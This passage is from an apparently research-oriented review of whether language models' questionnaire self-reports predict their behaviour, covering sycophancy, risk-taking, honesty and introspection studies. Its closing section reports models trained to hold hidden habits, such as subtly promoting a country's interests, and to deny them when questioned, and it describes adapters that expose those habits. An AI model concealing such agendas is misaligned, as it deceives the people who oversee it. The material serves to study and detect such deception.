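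The sample is also small. The researchers excluded one model from this comparison because it could not follow the task instructions, and 11 of the remaining 12 came from three families. With 12 independent models, an observed correlation of −0.4 would be compatible with true values from about −0.8 to +0.2. The study gives good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model is fair, but it doesn't establish that low scores generally go with worse behaviour.

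### Questions about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had asked the wrong questions, so they used questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour. In this psychological theory, a person's intention to do something depends on attitude (whether doing it seems good), subjective norm (whether others expect it) and perceived behavioural control (whether the person feels able to do it), and the intention leads to the behaviour. The questionnaires specify the action, its target, the context and the time. A model rated its intention to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds of the card game, rather than rating a general statement about caution.

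Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, about different policies. The card game versions covered loss-averse and gain-seeking play, and the sycophancy versions covered using independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered both versions under 27 settings, giving 54 runs per task, and the prompts did not tell it to behave consistently with its answers. The researchers correlated the ratings with how closely the model's behaviour followed the policy in question, both with the questionnaire and task in one conversation and with them in separate conversations.

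| Task | Rating of the specific behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Strongest Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.09 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit bias task, not far below the human benchmark of 0.47, and 0.25 with it. The task can be justifiably excluded because the theory concerns deliberate behaviour and implicit bias is supposed to be automatic, but the comparison with people depends heavily on that choice. Across all four tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, so even two models from the same developer don't share whatever produces the agreement.

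Perceived behavioural control is close to self-efficacy. When models rated it and played the card game in the same conversation, the ratings correlated with play at only 0.14. In separate conversations, the relationship within models was close to zero (standardised slope 0.03). Asking a model about a specific ability did not make its answers much better at predicting behaviour here, although the task involved choosing a strategy rather than solving a problem.

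The specific questions clearly outperformed the Big Five, but the comparison was uneven. Each setting had two versions of the specific questionnaire, which widened the differences in both ratings and behaviour. The Big Five questionnaire had only one version and created no such contrast. The researchers acknowledge this asymmetry but argue that specificity is the advantage they wanted to test.

### How a shared conversation creates agreement

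When a model answers a questionnaire and then performs a task in the same conversation, the questions and its answers are still in its context. It may act consistently with the ratings it has just given. The questions may also serve as a hint about how to behave, since 13 statements about using independent judgement suggest that policy even without an instruction to follow it. In either case, the ratings and the behaviour can agree even if the model has no lasting disposition to behave that way.

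The sycophancy results show how large this effect can be. The models switched to the user's side on 55% of the dilemmas with no questionnaire, 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and almost none after questions about independent judgement.

A made-up example shows how a difference like this can produce a correlation. Suppose a model always rates its intention at 6 when asked about independence and at 4 when asked about deferring, then follows the independent policy on 100% of dilemmas and the deferring policy on 43%. Across all 54 runs, the correlation between rating and behaviour is 1. But within each group of 27 runs given the same questions, neither the rating nor the behaviour varies, so the rating adds no information beyond which questionnaire the model received.

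For sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the runs formed two separate clusters, one per version of the questionnaire, so the 54 runs provide far less evidence than 54 independent observations would. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also paired runs with identical settings and tested whether a bigger change in intention between the two versions went with a bigger change in behaviour. The correlation between these changes was −0.02 for sycophancy and 0.46 for risk-taking. The card game used to measure risk-taking therefore provides better evidence than the sycophancy task of a link between intention and behaviour within a conversation, despite its low headline correlation.

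Separating the conversations removed the hint. The models' sycophancy ratings stayed fairly similar between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one had no consistent relationship to their behaviour in the other under matching settings (−0.02). In Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the behaviour almost reversed, with correlations of about −0.9. Some models that had hardly ever deferred after the questions about independence deferred on 75% to 100% of dilemmas without them. A safety check that put both parts in one conversation would have passed these models as independent.

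A questionnaire can change what a model does next even if it does not mention the task. After the Big Five questionnaire, the models deferred on 17% of dilemmas instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. The scores still predicted almost nothing. Being given the questionnaire, or the instructions that came with it, evidently mattered more than the answers the model gave.

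An experiment could separate the influence of the questions from that of the answers by keeping the questions the same and editing the model's ratings before the task begins, replacing its 6s with 2s. If the model's behaviour then matches the edited ratings, the model is being consistent with text in its context. If its behaviour doesn't change, the behaviour must come from the questions or from something more stable in the model.

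### Links that remain in separate conversations

The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the conversations were separate, but that average depended mostly on three models: Llama 3.3 70B (0.97), Qwen3-235B (0.95) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.86). Seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or less. The averaging method converts correlations to another scale first, which gives extra weight to values near 1. These three models would have produced an average of 0.44 even if the other eight had all been at zero. The result shows that a few models' attitudes matched their behaviour closely, but it is weak evidence about models in general.

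The negative result for implicit bias also held up. Taken at face value, it means models with stronger intentions to sort words fairly sort them in a more stereotyped way. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who strengthen a bias by trying to suppress it, but do not claim that a model's intention causes its bias.

The negative correlation has a simpler possible explanation. The models sorted the words in nearly the same way in both arrangements (0.98), whatever the questionnaire had been about. A model that always sorts by stereotype follows the "fast and intuitive" policy better than the "unbiased" one. If it also rates its intention to be unbiased more highly, as safety training would encourage, the correlation will be negative because the higher ratings go with the policy it fails to follow. The paired runs support this explanation, because the relationship between them was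 slightly positive (0.16). The models' stated intentions do differ from their behaviour, but trying harder probably doesn't make the mismatch worse.

Giving the models personas did not restore the missing correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour. When the models played 30 assorted characters, such as a retired businessman or a former Olympic discus thrower, their ratings became more repeatable. However, the correlation for sycophancy in separate conversations only rose from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell to 0.38. These characters may have given the models little reason to behave differently, because a background in discus throwing doesn't clearly imply how someone ought to respond to a user's moral opinion.

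### Whether the tasks measure dispositions

If a questionnaire and a task disagree, the task may be at fault. The Columbia Card Task, for one, mixes willingness to take risks with skill at probability. Suppose each good card earns 10 points, the penalty is 50, and one of the 32 cards is a loss card. A model that turns over k cards can expect this score:

expected score = (1 − k/32) × 10k − (k/32) × 50

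With one loss card, the best choice is to turn over 13 or 14 cards. This drops to 7 with two loss cards and 4 with three. A model that turned over 8 cards every time would look timid with one loss card and reckless with three, when it might only be ignoring the odds. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the average of 8.9 cards without a questionnaire as loss-averse. But the best choices in these three cases average about 8, so a model that tried only to maximise its score could have a similar average. Comparing each choice with the best available one would help distinguish caution from poor arithmetic.

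The sycophancy score has a different weakness. It counts every switch to the user's side, including any that would have happened if the researchers had just repeated the question. At higher temperatures, a model may well change its answer anyway. Repeating the question without stating an opinion would provide a baseline. The dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so giving some weight to another person's view is not obviously a fault. A model could defer on close moral questions and still correct a user's factual errors.

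Implicit bias may be the least convincing of the four measures of a disposition. The human test it comes from measures how quickly people sort words, on the theory that they cannot fully control their speed. The model writes its answer with no time pressure and cannot say that a word belongs to neither group. Its choices show that it knows the stereotype and will use it when it has to pick. They don't show whether it would treat two job candidates differently, which Jung and colleagues' letters and housing recommendations address more directly. A preference for one option can also distort the results of choice tasks, as Meyer and colleagues found with lotteries.

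The honesty task is the most awkward to interpret because the behaviour it records consists mostly of confidence ratings. A model that answers 10 every time is perfectly consistent between the two ratings, however little it knows, and its calibration depends entirely on how many answers it gets right. A sincere model with poor knowledge of its own limits would score badly. Honesty was the only task on which specific questions had a substantial positive correlation with behaviour in a separate conversation, but that correlation was largely between two sets of self-ratings.

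## Questionnaire answers compared with ordinary conversation

Han and colleagues borrowed laboratory tasks from psychology, such as turning over cards and sorting words into two groups. Tasks like these give researchers a lot of control, but people rarely ask a chatbot to do them, and a model may handle an unfamiliar game quite differently from a request for advice. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model mostly cares about how it handles the request for advice. Several teams have therefore compared questionnaire scores with replies to the kinds of messages that users send.

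Researchers need a way to score conversational replies. Human ratings come closest to what a user would notice, but they are slow to collect and raters often disagree. Using another language model as the rater makes it practical to collect thousands of ratings, but may add that model's own biases. Software can count words or disclaimers exactly, but counts cover only simple traits such as wordiness. Researchers can also prepare replies in advance and calculate how probable each one is under the model. This method needs no raters for the model's output, but it requires access to token probabilities and doesn't cover replies that nobody prepared.

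### Probabilities of prepared replies

A team at Seoul National University used probabilities to build profiles of eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families. The team used 104 messages from real chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, each with five prepared replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in short questionnaires about their values and personality. A reply counted as agreeable if more agreeable people tended to rate it as closer to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30).

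The score of a reply is its log-probability:

log P(reply | message) = sum of log P(token | message and earlier tokens)

A model's agreeableness is the average score of the agreeable replies. The team calculated the other Big Five traits and ten values, such as benevolence and power, in the same way. They then ranked the traits and the values within each model and compared the rankings with those from four questionnaires. The table shows average rank correlations across the eight models.

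| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Long questionnaire and replies, averaged per token | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Short questionnaire and replies, averaged per token | −0.16 | 0.14 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other far better than with the replies. This comparison is slightly unfair because the short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones and should agree with them. Results also differed greatly between models. On the Big Five, the average correlation between replies and the two questionnaires was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-72B and −0.65 for Gemma 3 27B, although correlations based on rankings of only five traits can easily be extreme by chance.

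Reply length is a bigger problem because every extra token lowers the score. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token reply scores −13.9 and a 40-token reply scores −27.7. Benevolence came first in seven of the eight models' reply profiles. This could reflect a shared disposition, or benevolent replies could just be shorter. Averaging the score per token removes most of the penalty, and the modest agreement on values then disappears.

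The prepared replies were also unlike what some of the models would write. The team mixed the five prepared replies to each message with ten that the model had written itself, and ranked all 15 by probability. For four of the eight models, the best prepared reply typically ranked between ninth and eleventh. Those models' profiles therefore describe preferences among replies they would rarely give.

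People's questionnaire scores were also weak predictors. They helped to predict which new replies a person would find similar to their own thinking, but explained less than half a per cent of the variance left after accounting for the reply, the person and the scenario. This isn't a direct comparison with the models, because single ratings are much noisier than a profile averaged over many replies. Still, the study's evidence that the two methods produce different profiles is stronger than its evidence that the profile from replies is the correct one.

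### Items that reveal what they measure

The Seoul team also looked at whether items about the same trait received similar scores. On the long Big Five questionnaire, grouping items by trait explained 49% of the variance in a model's item scores, where random grouping would explain about 9%. On the long values questionnaire, the figures were 53% and 23%. In the reply scores, grouping by trait explained no more of the variance than random grouping would.

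One explanation is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. The team showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every match without false alarms. The averages for the four questionnaires ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.09 for messages paired with prepared replies. This task doesn't require a personality, since a program that only compares the meanings of texts matched 77–81% of questionnaire items to the right definition.

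A model rating itself on the item "has a forgiving nature" can link "forgiving" to agreeableness and give a high rating, because its developers probably trained it to be agreeable. It can do the same for every other agreeableness item, so its scores will be consistent and flattering even if its advice to users is not especially forgiving. This fits the finding by Salecha and colleagues that models gave more desirable answers when there were more signs of a personality test. Models could recognise a test even more easily if they had memorised the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for measuring contamination, motivated by this concern.

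The 0.09 is less informative than it looks because the labels on the replies came from correlations in human data, not from the content of the replies. A careful human reader might therefore do badly too, and the team had no human results for this task.

A better test was to rewrite all 84 items of the two long questionnaires so that they described concrete behaviour. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the variance explained by the traits fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, which was not statistically significant.

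Rewriting can reduce consistency for other reasons, since a concrete item covers less of a trait and many of the new items, such as double-checking the locks before bed, make little sense for a chatbot. This extra noise should also have weakened the agreement with the replies, but the average correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits. These increases are uncertain with eight models, but one would expect an increase if obvious wording had been distorting the scores.

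The self-efficacy item about difficult problems is just as transparent. A less obvious item might be "When a program still fails after five attempts, I look for a sixth approach," which a researcher could also check.

Tests with personas provided further evidence that questionnaires can overstate what carries over to conversation. The team told seven models to answer as, for example, a young person or a right-wing voter, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.60 on the long values questionnaire and −0.03 in the replies. The models could evidently imitate how such people tend to fill in a questionnaire, but the personas did not make the replies those people would prefer more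 probable.

### A questionnaire about the behaviour of models

Models' self-reports may fail only because the questions were written for people. A model might have no meaningful level of extraversion but still be able to report that it adds too many disclaimers. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

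The 300 items cover habits that researchers have seen vary between models, such as agreeing with users too readily, refusing harmless requests and hedging. There are 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

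Factor analysis reduced the 240 statements to 100, grouped into five factors. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness covers caution and refusal. Boldness covers original and opinionated answers, and verbosity covers preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor.

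Contreras then sent the models 20 prompts written as a user might write them, including a casual request for restaurant recommendations that left room for strong opinions without asking for them. Each of the 25 models replied five times to each prompt, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

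| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Noisy ratings can't explain all of the low correlations in the first column. A perfect self-report could still correlate with them at about 0.56 for verbosity and 0.79 for guardedness. Guardedness is the clearest failure because people rated it most reliably and largely agreed with the judges about it. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers placed it as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers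 placed it two standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest value the noise allows, perhaps because talking too much is easy to observe and not especially shameful. But self-rated verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote, compared with 0.26 for disclaimers and 0.35 for unrequested offers. If self-rated verbosity tracks anything, it tracks unrequested additions more closely than length.

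Text counts need checking as well. Contreras also listed phrases that signal refusal, but people rated models that used more of them as less guarded (−0.42), so the count was dropped as a measure of guardedness.

These results weaken the objection that questionnaires fail only when they measure human constructs. The questions were about things that models do, and the answers still had little to do with how the models behaved. The format could still be a problem. The statements and the four-option scenarios were supposed to cover the same habits, but their rankings of the models were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07), so a model's answers may depend on whether it rates a sentence or chooses a response. The 20 prompts, which Contreras adapted from an earlier set written before the five factors existed, could also be too few to bring out each habit.

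The sample of 25 models limits what the study can establish about any single factor. With 25 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and these models were not fully independent because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each supplied several. The 95% confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so that exception could be due to chance. For responsiveness it runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation. The average over the five factors has a narrower interval, from −0.07 to 0.18, so self-reports of this kind are unlikely to be moderately accurate overall, at least for these prompts.

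### Agreement with people and with model judges

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings, so a study using only model judges would have reached a more favourable conclusion about the self-reports. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but this p-value was not corrected for the other tests.

Noise could explain part of the gap, because the judges rated every reply and people rated about one in eight, but correcting the human correlation for unreliability raises it only to 0.26. The judges' agreement with the self-reports held after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so it doesn't appear to come from a preference for long or heavily formatted replies.

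Another possibility is that the judges and the tested models have learned similar ideas about what a good assistant is like. A model that describes itself as adaptable and engaging may then write replies that another language model recognises as adaptable and engaging, even if people don't see them that way. Contreras tested for this with a simple inequality. If a single shared quality explained all the agreement between self-reports, judges and people, then:

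r(self-report, people) ≥ r(self-report, judges) × r(people, judges)

The right-hand side is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, and the actual correlation is lower, at 0.18. This suggests self-reports and judges share something that people's ratings lack. But the difference is uncertain enough that one shared quality could still be the whole explanation.

Agreement with model judges is weak support for a questionnaire because the judges can share the same bias. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on average, so they do pick up much of what people notice. But their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. Adding more judges or checking that they agree wouldn't reveal a shared bias. Contreras kept judges from rating models made by their own developers, but this removes only the most obvious kind of favouritism.

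### The same statement as a rating and as a dilemma

Self-reports should predict behaviour better when the questions closely match the behaviour than when they ask about broad traits. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google, 2026) bases its behavioural test directly on questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

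The researchers first reworded 161 statements as advice. For example, a statement about seeing things from the viewpoint of someone who has upset you became a recommendation to do so. Gemini 3 then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, with one option that followed the recommendation and one that went against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,357 remained. To test the checkers, the researchers paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements. The checkers rejected 87% of these, compared with 8% of those paired correctly. Ten people then chose the better option in each dilemma.

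The 25 models replied to each dilemma 20 times in their own words, and Gemini 3 Flash identified which option each reply recommended. The models also rated their agreement with the reworded statements from 1 to 7. The main comparison between the replies and these ratings used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because on the others a model might follow an obvious social norm regardless of its own tendency.

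All 25 models rated themselves below 4, the midpoint, on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The two midpoints aren't equivalent, because how often a model recommends acting at once depends on how tempting Gemini 3 made that option. The dilemmas used were also the ones that divided people, so a model could really favour thinking before acting and still recommend haste in many of them for good reasons.

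The order of the models is better evidence because every model faced the same dilemmas. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models with higher self-ratings often did not show more of the trait in their advice. Individual models also did not consistently follow the statements they agreed with more strongly, and for several traits the relationship was negative. The researchers plotted these relationships without giving correlations, so their strength is hard to compare with Contreras's 0.09. Random variation in the replies is unlikely to explain these mismatches, since the models usually recommended the same option more than 90% of the time, even when people were evenly split.

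In a separate summary of the work, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) say they did not set out to settle the debate about self-reports. But their study counters one common defence of questionnaires, because the statements were specific and concerned the same kind of advice that the models went on to give, and people had checked the connection.

### Personality as users perceive it

Unlike these studies, *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had people talk with chatbots and then rate the chatbots' personalities. It used 500 chatbots based on GPT-4o, each with a different personality written into its instructions. The chatbots filled in personality questionnaires, and 500 users talked with them during one of five kinds of task.

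Zou and colleagues found only weak correlations between chatbots' self-reported traits and the traits users perceived in them. Each chatbot had about one user, so the perceived scores also reflect that user's rating habits, which lowers the correlations.

However, the design favoured the questionnaires in another way, because the same instructions determined both how a chatbot described itself and how it talked. A chatbot told to be outgoing could agree with the items about being outgoing and also chat cheerfully, even if its answers would not otherwise predict its conversation. Different models in their default state share no such instructions, so questionnaires may do even worse at comparing them. Zou and colleagues' results are most useful to chatbot designers who want to know whether the intended personality comes across. Even for them, a questionnaire is a rough guide at best, because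 users' impressions also depended on the task.

The self-reports were also weakly related to how highly users rated the interaction. Those ratings are a poor test of the self-reports' accuracy, since a chatbot could correctly describe itself as reserved and still be pleasant to deal with, but the weak relationship matters to anyone choosing a chatbot by its questionnaire scores.

### How close the samples are to deployed use

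Each study made some part of the conversation realistic and controlled the rest.

| Study | User's message | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul team | Taken from chat logs, Reddit and an advice column | Prepared in advance |
| Contreras | 20 prompts in the style of casual users | Written freely |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Dilemmas written by Gemini 3 | At most two sentences, recommending one option |
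| Zou and colleagues | Written live by a user with an assigned task | Written freely, over a whole conversation |

The restrictions in the Google study matter most. Taubenfeld and colleagues added them because, in early trials, most models often replied that both options were possible and wrote long lists of considerations. A user who asks whether to confront a colleague might therefore get a balanced discussion from either of two models that the study classified as opposites. The forced recommendation may reveal a real leaning, but in everyday use the reluctance to choose could be more noticeable.

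Logs of real conversations should be the best evidence, but so far researchers have taken only users' questions from them. The Seoul team took messages from two collections of chatbot conversations and ignored the replies users had received. None of the four studies compared questionnaire scores with replies sent to the public.

Scoring the replies in those logs would not be enough, because different models attract different users. A model popular with programmers might look terse and one popular with lonely people might look warm, even if both would answer the same message the same way. Researchers could instead send the same logged opening messages to every model, under the system prompts that companies use, and have people rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. This works less well after the first exchange, because a user's second message responds to the original model's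 reply, and another model would be continuing a conversation it might never have had.

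## Comparing models before and after training

Nearly all the studies so far tested finished models. If a finished model describes itself as calm, kind and good at solving problems, calling that description a trained response style implies that the model would have described itself differently without a particular kind of training. Testing only the finished model can't show this, because its flattering answers could also come from the human self-descriptions in the text it first learned to predict. Researchers need to compare the model at different stages of training, or change the training and see whether its answers change.

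Researchers also need to measure the model's behaviour before and after training. Suppose training raises a model's self-rated agreeableness. If its behaviour stays the same, the training has only changed how it answers. If its behaviour also becomes more agreeable, the training has probably created a disposition, and the self-report may reflect it. This result would still be ambiguous, because the training data could have taught the behaviour and the self-description separately. For example, training replies that demonstrate patience often also include remarks about being happy to help.

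Assistant training usually has several stages. A model may first imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then learn from pairs of better and worse replies, and then receive rewards for the best of its own attempts. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so testing a single sequence can't separate a stage's effect from those of earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, followed by either of the other two methods, or followed by both in either order. The stages before the last normally use balanced examples, so that most models enter the final stage without a strong preference.

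All five training paths begin with supervised fine-tuning because that stage teaches the model to reply with an option number. Part of the difference in scores between a base model and its finished version may therefore come from learning how to fill in a questionnaire.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Han and colleagues compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model the Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires repeatedly, as in their behavioural study. They then used a regression to predict from the scores whether a model had been instruction-tuned.

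A rise of one standard deviation in a model's openness score multiplied the odds that it was instruction-tuned by about 4.4. The same rise in agreeableness multiplied the odds by about 2.1, and a rise in neuroticism of the same size cut them by about 70%. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference. Han and colleagues describe the openness result as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between tuned and untuned models, but a coefficient from this kind of regression doesn't measure that gap. The direction of the change is clearer than its size. The agreeableness result was barely significant and, with only six pairs of models, could easily be chance.

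The tuned models' answers also varied less on every scale except agreeableness, but it is unclear by how much. The text of the first version gives a fall of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60–66%. The second version repeats all of these percentages. They may refer to different measures of spread, since only the caption names one. The abstract published with Han and colleagues' 2026 conference version still claims greater stability but gives no percentage.

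Some of this change could come from the model learning to answer the questions. A base model that picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would average 3 on every trait. With nine items per trait, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.47 between runs. Any training that got the model to respond to the items would make its scores steadier and probably move them away from 3.

If the base models did understand the items, however, steadier and more desirable answers after training would fit two explanations equally well. Training may have changed the model's disposition, since instruction tuning rewards patient and polite replies, and a model that had become reliably patient could describe itself that way every time. The model may instead have learned only to imitate how assistants describe themselves. Those descriptions are flattering and much alike, so imitating them would also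 produce steady, desirable answers.

Han and colleagues found that in the tuned models, higher self-regulation scores went with higher scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and with lower scores on neuroticism. In the base models, only the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were significant. The tuned models' pattern mostly resembles the one in people, which could mean that training gave them a more coherent personality. But the same pattern would appear if a model described itself more favourably on some runs than on others.

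A much larger study makes the second reading more plausible. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Scores on four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned versions again suggested that training moves scores in the socially desirable direction.

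Han and colleagues' behavioural tasks can't show whether training changed behaviour, because they included only instruction-tuned models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared four base models with their tuned versions, using a values questionnaire and the probabilities the models gave to prepared replies to users' messages. After tuning, scores for prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaire, but in only seven of 12 based on the replies, which is about what chance would produce.

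Training still changed the replies. Across all ten values, these changes were similar from one pair of models to another (cosine similarity 0.78), but they didn't match the changes in the same pair's questionnaire answers (−0.10). They should have matched if training had created a new disposition that showed up in both. However, the scoring method penalises long replies, so a change in reply length alone could have produced a similar change in every pair.

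Song and colleagues also found that the effect of training depended on how obvious the questions were. On the original items, the value an item was meant to measure explained 42% of the variance in the base models' ratings and 61% in the tuned models'. On items rewritten to disguise the value, it explained about 45% in both. The effect of training was smaller on the disguised items in all four model pairs, but four pairs are too few for statistical significance. The Big Five questionnaire showed no consistent pattern. This is some of the better evidence for a trained response style, because it suggests that tuning taught the models what to say about a value once they recognised it.

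Tuned models are also steady only in comparison with untuned ones. Tosato and colleagues found that personality scores were unstable, and the instability was about as large on questionnaires adapted for language models as on the human ones.

### Training in a behaviour and asking about it

A researcher who trains a behaviour into a model knows what an accurate self-report would be. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky lotteries, without training them to describe it. When asked about their predisposition, the models called themselves risk-seeking, as Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model trained on insecure programs could state, "The code I write is insecure" (quoted in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

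*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. In the third, the model tries to get a user to say a secret word without using the word itself. The table shows how often the models' self-reports matched their training.

| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Matching answers |
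|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky lotteries | How risk-seeking are you, from 0 to 100? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | What does the word you want the user to say mean? | 56% |

Experiments like these provide the strongest evidence that a model's self-description can reflect its actual behaviour. The researchers trained the behaviour into the model, so they don't have to infer it from a task that might measure something else. The training examples showed the behaviour but didn't describe it, so the model couldn't repeat a description from them. The correct answer was also often unflattering. A model that was biased towards flattering answers, or that gave the usual answer for an AI assistant, would say that its code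 was secure.

Bozoukov and colleagues have evidence against the idea that fine-tuning had made the models ready to admit to anything bad. They could reproduce the self-reports by adding a single fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced matching answers only 10–22% of the time.

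The steering vectors also suggest a less impressive explanation, which is that a constant push towards the idea of risk could make a model both choose risky lotteries and write "risk" when asked what it prefers. Its self-report would then be accurate without drawing on any information about its own choices. Asking the model how a friend or another assistant would choose could help test this. If it describes everyone as risk-seeking, the training has affected more than its description of itself. Bozoukov and colleagues don't report this comparison or the models' answers from before the training, so it is hard to tell how impressive the lower percentages are.

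An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, such as giving a flat's price three times as much weight as its size. The models then reported their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them before the experiment, and no answer was more flattering than another. A general push towards one idea would also be unlikely to produce several correct numbers.

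### When models fail to report what they learned

Models are much worse at describing a trained behaviour when the question doesn't mention it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models to have odd habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home. They then asked the models general questions, including whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described the trained habit less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better.

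Bozoukov and colleagues' questions named the subject, which may explain much of the difference. Questionnaire items also name their subject, so they resemble the easier test. But naming the subject also makes it easier for a model to give the expected answer without any self-knowledge.

The models often contained information about their habits even when they didn't report it. Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on, called an introspection adapter, to make many models with known habits describe those habits. They then attached it to models with new habits, and the share of correct descriptions rose to 37.7% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% in the largest.

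The adapter worked less well on habits that a model already had before adapter training began. In two tests, it described such habits 8–10% of the time, compared with 22–26% when the researchers added the same habits afterwards. This matters because questionnaires mostly ask about a model's ordinary dispositions, not ones a researcher has just added. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that the self-awareness produced by narrow fine-tuning also degrades when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger.

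Developers can also train a model to conceal a behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on 56 existing models. Each had a hidden habit, such as subtly promoting a country's interests, and had been trained further not to admit it. Two of these models never described their habits when questioned directly, even though they still had them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their habits correctly at least some of the time.

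These models show that training can change what a model says about itself without changing how it behaves. The denial here is a trained response style in the causal sense, because the researchers know which training produced it. The models don't show how often ordinary assistant training has the same effect, because developers don't normally try to make an assistant lie about its habits.

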